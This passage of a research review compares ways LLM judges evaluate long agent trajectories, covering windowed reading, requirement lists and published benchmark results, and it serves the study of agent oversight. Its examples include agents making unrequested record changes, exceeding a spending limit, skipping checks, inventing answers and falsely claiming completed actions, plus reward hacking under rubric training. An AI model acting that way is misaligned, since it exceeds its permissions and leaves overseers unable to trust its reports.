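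A requirement judge may also fail to find the evidence. In tests by Wang and colleagues, even the best search returned everything needed for only 78.4% of questions. A window judge can't skip a step like this, but it can read a step without noticing what is wrong with it. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested judges that review an agent's actions before the agent carries them out, and moved the error to different positions in the window. In windows of eight steps, a model with 14 billion parameters caught every error at the last step but only 23.7% of those at the fourth. The judges did not have the results of earlier steps in the window, so the effect may be smaller when they review a finished run. A requirement judge can at least report that evidence is missing. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* lets the judge abstain on a checklist item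 when the saved trajectory does not show enough evidence.

The premise about completeness is the weakest, because a judge may not read a step that is unrelated to the listed requirements. The usual remedy is a separate pass for unlisted side effects, like the one in the Universal Verifier. But this concedes part of the argument for requirement lists, because the extra pass looks for problems outside the requirements.

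### The refund run in windows of 30 steps

The refund run shows what each method misses. Suppose whoever wrote the requirement list used only the wording of the task. The list then has four requirements: refund the late orders, spend at most €500, check eligibility before each refund, and email a summary to finance. It omits the ban on other changes to customer records because the task never mentions that ban. Suppose also that the agent checked the first two customers' eligibility a few steps before paying them.

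| Window | Relevant steps | What the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Check on the first customer; €180 refund at step 22 | No problem |
| 31–60 | Check on the second customer; €190 refund at step 58 | No problem |
| 61–90 | Address change at step 77; check on the third customer at step 88 | The agent changed an address that nobody asked it to change |
| 91–120 | €170 refund at step 101; summary to finance | The agent paid a refund without checking eligibility |

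If one reported problem is enough to fail a run, the window judge fails this one. The verdict is right, but one of the judge's two reasons is false, and no window shows that the agent spent €540. The requirement judge also fails the run. It adds up the three payments, then looks for a check that matches the last refund and finds it at step 88. But nothing on its list leads it to look at step 77.

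The two methods can also disagree on the verdict. If the last refund had been €100, the total would have been €470 and the agent would have met all four listed requirements, so the requirement judge would have passed a run in which the agent changed a customer's address without permission. If the agent had also left the address alone, the run would have been faultless, but the window judge would still have failed it for a missing check.

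The window judge could answer "cannot tell" whenever the check might be in an earlier window. This would remove the false alarm, but the judge would give the same answer if the agent had never made the check.

### What overlap can repair

The simplest fix is to overlap the windows. Let each window have w steps and share δ of them with the next, so that a new window starts every w − δ steps. Two steps d apart always share a window if d ≤ δ. If δ < d < w, they share one with probability (w − d) / (w − δ), depending on where the boundaries fall. If d ≥ w, they never share one.

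The last eligibility check and its refund are 13 steps apart, so an overlap of 15 steps is enough. The windows are now 1–30, 16–45, 31–60 and so on, and the window from 76 to 105 contains both steps. However, the window from 91 to 120 contains only the refund, so its judge will still raise the false alarm. To prevent this, the program has to tell each judge to report only on steps that no earlier window has covered and to treat the others as context. With this overlap, the judges read most of the run twice.

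Overlapping the windows does not help with the spending limit. The first and last refunds are 79 steps apart, so a window would need 80 steps to contain them all. In a window that long, the judge can again read errors without noticing them.

### Running notes and better boundaries

Running notes can fix both mistakes. After each window, the judge writes down what later windows will need, such as "€370 refunded so far; third customer passed the check". The judge of the last window can then add €170 to get €540 and confirm that the refund had a check. But the judge needs instructions to note amounts and checks, and the obvious way to provide them is to give it the list of requirements.

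*VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark from Meituan's LongCat team, does this. Its agents handle food delivery, restaurant and travel requests in conversations of roughly 50 to 100 turns. The judge reads overlapping windows and carries forward both relevant information and a record with one entry per requirement:

s = (s₁, …, sₖ), where sⱼ = 1 once the agent has met requirement j in any window

A run succeeds only if every entry is 1 after the last window. Once an entry becomes 1, it stays 1, which works for conditions that the agent must reach at some point, such as sending a summary, but not for limits and bans. In the refund run, the agent has spent €180 by the end of the first window, which is within the limit. If the judge marks the limit as met at that point, the later payments can't change the mark. One of the benchmark's own sample requirements, that the user eats only vegetarian food, has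 the same problem, since an agent could order a suitable dish early and add an unsuitable one later. For such requirements, a violation in any window should be permanent, and the judge should mark the requirement as met only after the last window.

Two systems for selecting training data try to put the boundaries in better places. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) introduces STITCH, which addresses windows that end between an action and its result. A judge that sees only the action may think it failed, and the next judge sees a result with no cause. STITCH chooses the end of window k, written tₖ, as follows:

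tₖ = min(Sₖ ∪ {tₖ₋₁ + L_max})

Sₖ contains the safe places to cut, such as after a tool's output, that are at least a minimum length past the previous boundary. The program cuts at the first of these, or at the maximum length L_max if it finds none sooner. The judge also receives a summary of what came before and updates it for the next window. A final call combines all the segments' scores.

In the refund run, safe cuts alone would change nothing, and only the summary could help. Step 90 is complete, with its action and its result, so a program may cut there and still separate the check from the refund.

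*SWE-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups consecutive steps with a common purpose into segments, such as all the steps an agent takes to trace where a piece of code is used. A fixed window can cut a segment in two, so the program finalizes its judgment of every segment in a window except the last, which it carries into the next window and evaluates again with the steps that follow. If the judge treated the check at step 88 and the refund at step 101 as parts of one segment, "handle the third customer", it would avoid the false alarm. It still could not produce the total unless the summary that also goes to the next window happened to include the amounts.

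Agents improved after training on data chosen by either system. Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved 26.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified before training, 34.4% after training on runs chosen by ordinary rejection sampling, and 43.4% after training on data chosen by STITCH. On the same benchmark, three models scored 3.0 to 7.8 percentage points higher when Zheng and colleagues selected good segments within runs than when they selected only whole runs. These results suggest that judging parts of a run helps in choosing training data. They do not show that the choice of boundaries caused the gains, because STITCH also screens whole runs statistically and neither group compared its boundaries with fixed ones.

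### OS-Themis: selected milestones or every step

*OS-Themis*, from March 2026, comes closer to a direct test. It judges agents that operate phones, desktops and websites, mainly to supply rewards for training. A selector picks milestones and, for each one, writes down what should have changed and why the task needs it. A verifier compares the screenshots before and after each milestone. A reviewer looks for gaps, such as a missing check that the agent saved its work, a standard that is too lenient, or an action that conflicts with the goal. A final judge reads the run, every version of the milestones, the verifier's results and the reviewer's comments.

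The selector chooses its milestones after seeing the run, whereas a list of requirements is written in advance. Both direct attention to a few steps.

The test set has 1,409 trajectories from five benchmarks covering Android, Ubuntu, Windows, macOS and the web. Of these, 700 succeeded and 709 failed by the benchmarks' own rules. The researchers removed one role at a time and ran two older judges, using Qwen3-VL-235B throughout. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the percentages.

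| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Failed runs accepted (of 709) | Successful runs rejected (of 700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.0% | 92.8% | 82.3% | 45 | 124 |
| Verifier checks every step, no selector | 83.3% | 79.7% | 88.9% | 158 | 78 |
| No verifier | 81.9% | 77.2% | 90.1% | 186 | 69 |
| No reviewer | 86.9% | 85.7% | 88.4% | 103 | 81 |
| Every milestone must pass, no final judge | 52.5% | 89.7% | 5.0% | 4 | 665 |
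| ZeroGUI: last two screens only | 79.6% | 85.5% | 70.9% | 84 | 204 |
| DigiRL: one screen at a time until one shows success | 67.4% | 66.6% | 69.0% | 242 | 217 |

For example, the full system accepted 576 (82.3%) of the 700 successful runs. These made up 92.8% of the runs it accepted, so it accepted 576 / 0.928 ≈ 621 runs, including 45 failures. When the verifier checked every step, the system accepted 622 successful runs, which were 79.7% of the 622 / 0.797 ≈ 780 runs it accepted. The other 158 were failures.

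Checking everything took more work but let through 113 more failed runs. It also rejected 46 fewer successful ones, so the system became more lenient and less accurate overall. The researchers attribute this to evidence dilution, in which many correct but trivial steps outweigh the one step that decides the outcome.

The selector also writes goals stating what a step should achieve, and these seem to matter at least as much as leaving out the other steps. When the researchers kept the selection but removed the written goals, precision fell to 84.6% and recall rose to 90.0%, which means the verifier accepted about 115 failed runs. The rise from 45 to about 115 is more than half of the full increase from 45 to 158.

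The version that required every milestone to pass accepted only 35 of the 700 successful runs. Agents often make a mistake and recover from it, so a successful run can include failed milestones. The reviewer is also asked to find suspicious steps, which probably adds milestones that fail. A failed milestone can serve as evidence but should not decide the verdict by itself.

DigiRL is an extreme form of positional judging, with one screen per window and a rule that accepts the run as soon as any screen appears to show success. Each added screen therefore gives the judge another chance to accept a failed run. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of mistaking each screen for success, it would accept 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% of failed runs with 50 screens. This explains how DigiRL could do worse than ZeroGUI, even though ZeroGUI's judge is shown far less. Larger windows and a different rule would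 avoid the problem, so the result isn't evidence against windows in general.

OS-Themis's advantage also depends on the model. Its accuracy was 8.4 points higher than ZeroGUI's with the large model in the table but only 3.9 points higher with Qwen3-VL-8B. In a later comparison by Sun and colleagues, which used Gemini, OS-Themis was slightly less accurate overall than a judge that read the supplied observations once.

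### What the difference does in training

For training, a judge with high recall can still be the worse choice. *OS-Themis* shows why with a simple case in which an agent produces a good run with probability p and a bad one otherwise. Let ρ be the probability that the judge rewards a good run and α the probability that it rewards a bad one. The average push towards good runs is then proportional to:

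p(1 − p)(ρ − α)

The judge's contribution is the difference ρ − α, which is 0.823 − 45/709 ≈ 0.76 for the full system, 0.67 when the verifier checks every step, and 0.59 for ZeroGUI. The reviewer adds little by this measure, since the system scores 0.74 without it.

The researchers then trained two small agents with rewards from different judges and tested them on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. SEAgent is a model that its developers trained specifically to judge.

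| Source of rewards | Qwen3-VL-4B agent | Qwen3-VL-8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI, 235B model | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, 8B model | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, 235B model | 51.3% | 54.7% |

OS-Themis produced better agents with an 8B model as judge than ZeroGUI did with a model almost thirty times as large. But AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so a three-point lead is three or four tasks. The larger gains are more convincing. When the researchers increased the number of training tasks from 96 to 1,024, the smaller agent reached 55.6%, about ten points above its starting score.

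They also used the judges to filter 15,110 recorded runs for the agents to imitate. Training on the runs that OS-Themis accepted improved the two agents by 6.9 and 5.0 points, more than training on runs chosen by either older judge. Training on all the runs made the agents worse.

### The case for reading every step

The best evidence for local reading is about locating errors, not deciding whether a run failed. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) divide a trajectory into spans, each a single unit of activity, such as a model call or a tool call. A judge scores each span on criteria such as whether the reasoning was sound, whether the agent followed instructions and whether the tool call achieved its purpose. By default, one failing span fails everything above it, including the whole run. Separate judge calls assess the agent's work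 as a whole, including whether it repeated itself or covered everything the user asked for.

They tested this on TRAIL, a set of 148 trajectories in which people had marked 841 errors. The trajectories come from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and from SWE-bench. The table compares their framework with a single model call that reads the whole trajectory. Both use GPT-5.4.

| | GAIA: framework | GAIA: single call | SWE-bench: framework | SWE-bench: single call |
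|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged spans that people also marked | 82.3% | 29.2% | 86.0% | 7.0% |
| Span and type of error both right | 61.6% | 14.6% | 63.8% | 1.4% |
| F1 for the types of error present | 0.547 | 0.434 | 0.698 | 0.504 |
| Runs too long to judge | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 22.6% |

The single call identified the kinds of error in a run fairly well but rarely located them. Reading span by span largely solved this problem, and it worked as well on the long SWE-bench runs as on the shorter ones. This is a strong reason for a developer who wants to fix an agent to use span-by-span reading.

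These results do not show that span readers catch more failures. The first row gives the share of flagged spans that were right, not the share of errors found, so a judge could score well by flagging only obvious errors. The labels are also inconsistent. In one trajectory, the agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with bad arguments, and the annotators blamed the tool call in two steps and the model call in the next two. The published scores are also for the whole framework, including the calls that cover the whole run.

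Those calls matter, as one GAIA run shows. The agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video, failed, and made them up. People marked four problems:

| Problem | Span by span | Run as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that found nothing relevant | Missed | Found |
| Repeated attempts after errors | Missed | Found |
| Badly formed tool call | Found | Missed |
| Invented answer | Found | Found |

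The span reader barely caught even the invented answer. It gave the final span a low score, but its explanation praised the format and accepted the figures as correct. A judge that cannot see that the search returned nothing has little reason to doubt a well-formed sentence with two numbers in it.

Failing a run for one bad span has the same weakness as an all-or-nothing verdict on a long list of requirements. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of sound spans, each independently of the others, would fail about 64% of faultless runs with 50 spans. Madvil and colleagues acknowledge that minor faults should not always count against a run, and their framework offers other rules, such as failing a run only when a certain share of its spans fail. That rule would miss the address change in the refund run, which is one bad step in 120.

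A judge can also find errors without dividing the record. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, condense the run and send it to a judge in a single call. To fit the run within 50,000 characters, their program removes repeated text and shortens steps that look normal before it shortens steps with warnings or errors. It keeps events in order. They compared this method with AgentRx, which makes several calls per run, using GPT-5-mini for both. On 44 failed runs by a team of web and file agents, the single call came within one step of 66.2% of the errors people had marked, against 40.2% for AgentRx. It cost about a sixth as much over the two sets of runs they tested. Every run had failed, so the test didn't measure false alarms, but the result suggests that a single reading fails partly because raw logs are cluttered.

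### Reading each step, then checking conditions

CRATE, the method in *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, combines the two approaches. A model takes notes on every step, and a final call then checks the task's conditions against those notes.

This method handles counts well. In one test, the agent opened only one of the two articles the task required. CRATE caught the error because its notes recorded a single article, while a judge that read the whole filtered run at once accepted it. The notes on the refund run would probably include all three payments, so the final call could add them up. They would also mention the new address, but the final call checks only conditions stated in the task, so it would have no basis for rejecting the run over the address.

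The researchers tested CRATE on 62 runs from a real phone, 24 of which had succeeded. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| What the final call receives | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: failed runs accepted (of 38) | Successful runs rejected (of 24) | GPT-4o: failed runs accepted (of 38) | Successful runs rejected (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on each step and the final screen | 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
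| Raw screenshots and actions | 26 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Final screen only | 2 | 9 | 1 | 13 |

Qwen2.5-VL judged runs much better with the notes. When given the raw run instead, it accepted most of the failures. GPT-4o did almost as well without the notes as with them, so their value seems to depend on how well a model handles long, cluttered input. Both models are old, and current ones may gain less from the notes. The judge given only the final screen caught the most failures, but only because it rejected so many runs, including successful ones.

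CRATE also did better than a judge from an earlier project, A3, that checks milestones in sliding windows. When both used Qwen2.5-VL on the same phone runs, CRATE was right 83.9% of the time and the A3 judge 70.5%. The A3 judge used milestones that a model had written in advance. A3's own alternative, which looks only at the final state, was right 82.3% of the time, so poor milestones can evidently be worse than none.

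A variant called CRATE-S receives no task description and checks at each step whether the action is risky, for example because it deletes data or exposes private information. This kind of check could catch the address change. On 102 safe and 102 unsafe phone runs, CRATE-S with Qwen2.5-VL caught 68 of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 25 safe ones. With GPT-4o, it caught 92 but wrongly flagged 68. Checking every step without a list can find harm that no requirement covers, but at this level of accuracy people would have to review many false alarms.

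### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment seems to keep the model, the trajectories and the number of tokens fixed while varying only whether the judge works by window or by requirement. The OS-Themis test comes close because it keeps the model and the trajectories fixed. But it compares selected milestones with single steps, checking single steps takes more compute, and a final judge sees the whole trajectory in both cases.

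*Time to REFLECT* (2026) varies more of the relevant factors. It compares judging a whole record with judging single steps or passages, and scoring with and without a rubric. The researchers inserted one fault into each of a set of AI research agents' records, then asked judges to score the original and altered versions. A judge was correct only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The researchers conclude that finer-grained judging works better, especially for structural faults that require the judge to trace connections across stages. This counts against the view that local reading is weakest on such faults. However, their rubrics rate general qualities and don't list what a particular task requires. The judges also performed poorly throughout. In the main tests, no model was right more than 55% of the time on faults in reasoning, tool use or the final report, often because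 it gave both versions the same score.

Comparisons between requirement lists and windows have a serious confound, which is how many times the judge reads each run. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, judges each requirement in a separate call that includes every screenshot. According to *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, this agreed with people more closely than one overall judgment did. *MyPCBench* (2026) uses the same judge and averages 6.5 requirements per task, so the judge reads each run six or seven times. With non-overlapping windows, a judge reads each run only once. Some of the list's apparent benefit may therefore come from the extra readings, and a fair test would give the window judge as many.

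A proper test would compare at least three judges at the same cost: one that reads the run in windows and keeps running notes, one that gets selected evidence for each requirement, and one that reads a condensed version of the whole run. The failed runs should include faults visible in a single step, faults whose evidence is spread over the run, and faults that the requirement list does not mention. The mix of these faults alone could make either method score higher overall. The test should also include enough successful runs to measure false rejections, which several of the studies above leave out.

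In the meantime, anyone judging long runs has good reason to check the listed requirements against selected evidence, then read the run once from start to finish for other problems. This full reading should produce warnings for a person or a further check to examine rather than fail runs by itself, because even a small rate of false alarms per step adds up over a hundred steps.

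## Failures that no requirement names

A requirement list can leave out other kinds of problems besides the address change in the refund run. The table separates four gaps because a judge needs something different to close each one.

| Gap | In the refund task | What the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested side effect | The agent changes a customer's address | A reason to look at that step |
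| Skipped procedure | The agent refunds the right amount without checking eligibility, and sends the same reply as if it had checked | The steps, or a written procedure to compare them with |
| Unstated expectation | The summary to finance includes customers' full bank details | Knowledge of what the company would have wanted |
| Untested requirement | Every customer is eligible, so the agent never has to refuse a refund | A run in which the situation arises |

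In the last row, the agent has done nothing wrong, but someone could wrongly take a clean verdict as evidence that it would have refused.

### Side effects in otherwise finished work

To test whether judges notice a side effect, researchers need runs that look complete but are wrong in one respect. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) made such runs by swapping instructions. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions that differed in a requirement affecting success, then recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. Each recording should count as a success under its own instruction and a failure under the other. After review, the benchmark had 1,373 combinations of an instruction and a recording, 523 of them successes and 850 failures, with a median length of 121 steps.

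Suppose one instruction says to email the refund summary to finance, and a second says to email it to finance and post it to all staff. A recording of an agent following the second instruction shows everything the first one requires, plus a message to the whole company. That recording would meet every requirement on a list written from the first instruction.

Swapping the instruction tests whether a judge is sensitive to a single requirement, because the recording stays the same. The same recording can be a success under one instruction and a failure under another, so the judge can't infer the answer from its length or tidiness. To get both right, the judge has to detect the point on which the two instructions differ. When the researchers withheld the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted about 99% of the recordings, whether or not their instructions had been swapped.

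The benchmark sorts its failures into three types:

- **Critical mistake:** the run does not achieve the main goal. In one 115-step design task, the logo has a pentagon where the instruction asked for a triangle.
- **Bad side effect:** the run achieves the goal, but an unrequested action creates cost, risk, exposure or work to undo it. In one run, this was the publication of changelog content that nobody had asked to publish.
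- **Misunderstanding:** the run gets a detail wrong without outside harm, and a small edit would fix it.

The judges received the instruction and the trajectory but no list of requirements. On the 528 hardest items, the best judge, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex tools, had a balanced accuracy of 80.9%. It accepted 71.8% of the successes and rejected 90.0% of the failures. On 683 easier items, its balanced accuracy was 92.6%. The next table shows the share of each failure type that four judges identified across the whole benchmark.

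| Judge | Critical mistake | Bad side effect | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.7% | 24.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 12.1% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.5% | 7.3% | 87.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 60.4% | 5.6% | 74.3% |

The middle column counts a side effect as caught only if the judge both rejected the run and named the right type, so a low score there doesn't necessarily mean the judge missed the problem. GPT-5.5 let through about 30 of the 301 failures among the hard items. Even if all 30 were side effects, it still rejected at least 77 of the 107 side-effect cases there, or 72%. So it usually noticed that something was wrong but named the wrong type. That is good enough for a pass-or-fail verdict, but a company that sends only the labelled side effects to a person for review would miss most of them. Weaker judges may have missed more side effects entirely. Claude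 Opus 4.7 let through about 74 of the same 301 failures, and it accepted the run with the unrequested changelog.

Lù and colleagues warn that their results concern near misses and don't cover loops, crashes, stalls or gradual drift. The method excludes these failures because the recordings show competent people finishing a task, and swapping changes only the instruction. It cannot produce a run that keeps repeating one click or gradually drifts from the task. The annotators also planned the mismatches, and an agent's own side effects may be stranger.

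### Skipped procedures and why recall misleads

In the refund-desk test described earlier, a judge that read only the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that Mohammadi had inserted without changing that reply. Anyone who saw only those figures would conclude that the judge detects a good share of such faults. Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

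Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

Mohammadi calls this paired discrimination. A judge scores 1 if it flags every fault and no clean original, and 0 if it flags both equally often. The reply-only judge scored 0 on all four kinds of fault that did not change the reply.

The recall figures varied because the judge flagged some kinds of reply more often than others, even when the run was correct. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent passed the case on because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Mohammadi could insert a skipped eligibility check only where the agent was due to pay a refund, and the judge flagged 74% of the runs with that fault. A wrong tool call could go into any scenario, and the judge flagged 34% of those runs. The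 skipped check therefore appears about twice as easy to detect, although the judge could see neither fault.

The next table compares four judges over all six kinds of fault, including the two that change the reply.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only, 14-billion-parameter model | 61.3% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Every step, same model | 85.7% | 0% | +0.83 |
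| Every step, 8-billion-parameter model | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Eight coded rules | 66.7% | 0% | +0.60 |

Δ does not equal the first column minus the second because one clean run can be the original of several faulty ones, and some originals were missing from the test. The smaller model has the highest recall in the table, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its F1 score of 0.85 is what a judge would get in this test by flagging every run.

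Recall is also unstable. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and runs but a newer version of the software that serves the model, its recall on the four invisible kinds of fault fell to between 20% and 26%, while Δ stayed at 0.

The same subtraction is useful for AgentHorizon, although the review left some of its successes and failures unpaired. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 89.7% of the hard failures, almost the same share as GPT-5.5, but it also rejected 34.4% of the successes, compared with 28.2% for GPT-5.5. The difference is therefore 0.55 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.62 for GPT-5.5.

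Showing the judge every step solves most of the problem of skipped procedures, but the judge does better still when told to check each step. Mohammadi gave the 14-billion-parameter model the full trajectory but asked only whether the reply was sound. On the faults that left the reply unchanged, Δ was +0.69, compared with +1.00 when the instructions told the model to check each step. When asked only about the reply, the model still caught every missing eligibility check and every wrong amount, but it caught only 32 of 50 made-up item codes and 6 of 50 wrong tool calls.

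A judge may not apply a rule even when it is written down. The procedure in the prompt required the agent to assert only what its observations supported, yet the step-checking judge caught just 9 of 50 invented promises, and eight of those nine were the same sentence about a voucher. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, but the record shows no such cancellation. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

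Inserted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi let the same 14-billion-parameter model run the refund desk for 60 cases, and the coded checks found 13 failures, all from stopping too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had inserted. Seven of the agent's replies read like a proper resolution, while none of the inserted early stops did.

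### Expectations the user never stated

An agent can fail without breaking any instruction or written procedure. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests for such failures with 205 scenarios in which an agent operates a simulated iPhone. In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. Connecting the AirPods fulfils the literal request. But the phone is playing in stereo with the balance shifted to the right, so neither person would hear the full sound and one would hear it much more quietly. To pass, the agent must also switch on mono audio, centre the balance and make sure the podcast is still playing.

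A list written from the request alone would include the connection and the podcast. It could hardly include the balance, because the author would have to look at the phone's settings first. Writing the list before anyone sees the run keeps the author from fitting it to what the agent did, but the author should still inspect the starting state of the environment.

The scenarios fall into four groups:

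- **Unstated goals:** a request to silence the phone during a medical appointment may need an exception for emergency contacts.
- **Irreversible actions:** a request to delete old documents to free up space does not extend to active projects or files with no backup.
- **Privacy and security:** a request to forward an email thread to a new vendor does not extend to internal comments about pricing.
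- **Accessibility:** a user with impaired vision who asks for help with video calls may need larger text and voice guidance.

GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the requirements per scenario. The pass rate is low partly because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. In 156 runs that met some requirements and missed others, the agents often acted without looking at relevant settings, or switched on the main feature without the settings it depended on. They also changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary.

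More usefully for a judge, the researchers could turn these expectations into yes-or-no requirements, such as checking the backup status before deleting any file. Judging a requirement like this is ordinary work once it is listed, but it is hard to think of it and be sure that other people would agree. Two experts reviewed each scenario to exclude the scenario author's personal quirks, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that their own perspectives still shape what counts as an expectation. Guessing freely is also risky. Rosset and colleagues found that language models often add requirements that the task never stated or needed, and then penalise agents that did the actual job.

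### Requirements the run never put to the test

"Does not apply" is a fair verdict on a conditional requirement in a single run, but if every run gets that verdict, nobody has tested the requirement.

Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, measured how common this is for agent skills, reusable written instructions that an agent loads for a kind of work. They broke 202 skills down into 4,283 conditional requirements. One requires the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. The requirement is "not covered" if the agent never adds such values during a run; otherwise, the agent passes or fails it.

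Five combinations of model and agent software each attempted 87 tasks three times. On average, their runs covered only 38.7% to 45.5% of the requirements. Successful runs covered 50% to 61%, and failed runs 42% to 48%. The lowest overall average, 38.7%, is below both ranges, so the two sets of figures must have been calculated differently. The gap between successful and failed runs is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

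Agents also broke many of the requirements that their runs did cover. They followed 73.3% of them in successful runs and 69.5% in failed ones, so passing the task was weak evidence that the agent had followed the skill. A language model judged whether each run covered a requirement, and its labels matched people's 88.6% of the time, while two people's labels matched 98.1% of the time. Errors at that rate could shift the coverage figures by several points, but a test set that covered nearly every requirement would still have shown high coverage.

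Reading a finished run more carefully cannot fill this gap, because the evidence does not exist. If no customer in the refund task was ineligible, no inspection of the run or its environment will show how the agent treats one. This differs from cases where VeriCUA returns "unknown" because a recording doesn't show whether the agent met a requirement. Sun and colleagues note that access to the live environment can supply the missing evidence in those cases, but only where a program can inspect the environment.

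Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, let the judge create the missing situation. They test this in a life-simulation game with a family of five characters and 32 requirements for how a character should behave. The judge plays one member of the family. To test whether a character keeps its word, the judge might ask for a coffee and watch whether the character fetches one. The judge can also insult the character or break a promise.

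The researchers compared this judge with two others that used the same model but could only examine recorded sessions.

| | Judge that creates situations | Recording, with search tools | Recording, read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements with a pass or fail verdict | 92% | 54% | 56% |
| Agreement with people | 70% | 40% | 33% |
| Verdicts on conflict requirements | 100% | 22% | 19% |
| Agreement on conflict requirements | 96% | 17% | 17% |

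The agreement figures partly reflect coverage, because "insufficient evidence" counts as a disagreement even when the recording contains no evidence. Dividing agreement by coverage shows that the judge that creates situations was right in roughly 76% of the verdicts it gave, and the judge with search tools in roughly 74%. So nearly all of the first judge's advantage over the second seems to come from having evidence to judge more often. The judge that creates situations did poorly on requirements about memory, with 33% agreement, because the evidence for those is in the earlier history, not in the new situation.

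Active testing can give away the answer, as when a judge asks a character, "you haven't forgotten that you promised me a coffee, have you?" Ryu and colleagues added a check that rejects such questions. For the refund agent, a simpler test is enough. The tester can add an ineligible customer to the test data and run the task again. This should happen on a copy of the system, since a failed test would otherwise pay out real money.

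### Three remedies for an incomplete list

The most direct remedy is to write down more prohibited events, like the minefields in ToolSandbox. A specific ban is easy to judge, and code can often check it. But someone has to foresee the event, and as Rosset and colleagues point out, rubrics are not designed to list every way a task can go wrong.

A broad ban, such as "change nothing except what the refunds require", covers events that nobody foresaw, but it can also fail runs for harmless differences. Mohammadi tried a strict rule that required the agent to make the tool calls of the standard procedure in exactly the standard order. The rule caught all 50 of the inserted wrong tool calls and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. But when a model ran the refund desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other checks had passed. In 25 of the 27, the agent had handed the case to a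 person more than once, which is untidy but hardly a failure. In 17 of the 27, it had handed the case on without an eligibility check, and it is debatable whether that breaks a rule about checking before money moves.

A separate check for side effects, like the one in the Universal Verifier, doesn't require anyone to foresee the failure. It covers unrequested actions with material consequences, except those already penalised under the list of requirements. A typical example is an agent that buys the right product but adds a warranty. Such an action almost always makes the whole run count as a failure, but it lowers the separate score for how well the agent worked only in proportion to its seriousness. This distinction seems right, since a user who has to cancel a warranty did not get what they asked for, even if the agent did everything else well.

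Rosset and colleagues published error rates only for the complete system, which don't show how much this pass catches. The closest evidence comes from AgentHorizon, where the best judge rejected most side-effect cases but correctly labeled only about a quarter of them. A pass that checks only for side effects might do better than a judge that has to choose among three labels, but this hasn't been tested.

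The third remedy is an open-ended reading of the whole trajectory, guided only by the task. AgentHorizon tested judges that worked this way, and whether it was better to choose screenshots or receive them all at once depended on the model. GPT-5.5 did best when it chose what to open, about 12 screenshots per run. Its balanced accuracy on the hard items was 80.9% with that set-up and 68.6% when it received every screenshot at reduced size in a single call. Qwen 3.6 27B did better with the single call, at 77.6% against 70.4%, but it was lenient and rejected only 61.5% of the failures. The two set-ups also differed in their tools and in how they managed long inputs, so the amount of reading may not explain the difference.

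A judge reading without guidance also tends to miss faults that seem minor, like the wrong tool calls at the refund desk. If a written procedure exists, its rules should therefore go on the list, and the judge should use the open-ended reading only for faults that nobody could have written down in advance.

False alarms limit how far anyone can act automatically on the extra problems, whichever method finds them. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, but with a sample of that size, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, about 45% of its alarms would be false at that rate, compared with about 91% for the reply-only judge.

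### What an agent learns from an incomplete list

Gaps in the list of requirements matter more in training than in evaluation, because the agent changes in response to the score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with written answers to medical and science questions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and rewarded it for the weighted share of listed requirements that its answer met. A capable judge decided whether the answer met each requirement. The judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of requirements, so the experiment mostly isolates faults in the list from faults in the judging.

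After the model was trained on the medical questions, the panel of three models compared its new answers with its earlier ones. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the list, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale show how the answers had changed.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
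| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
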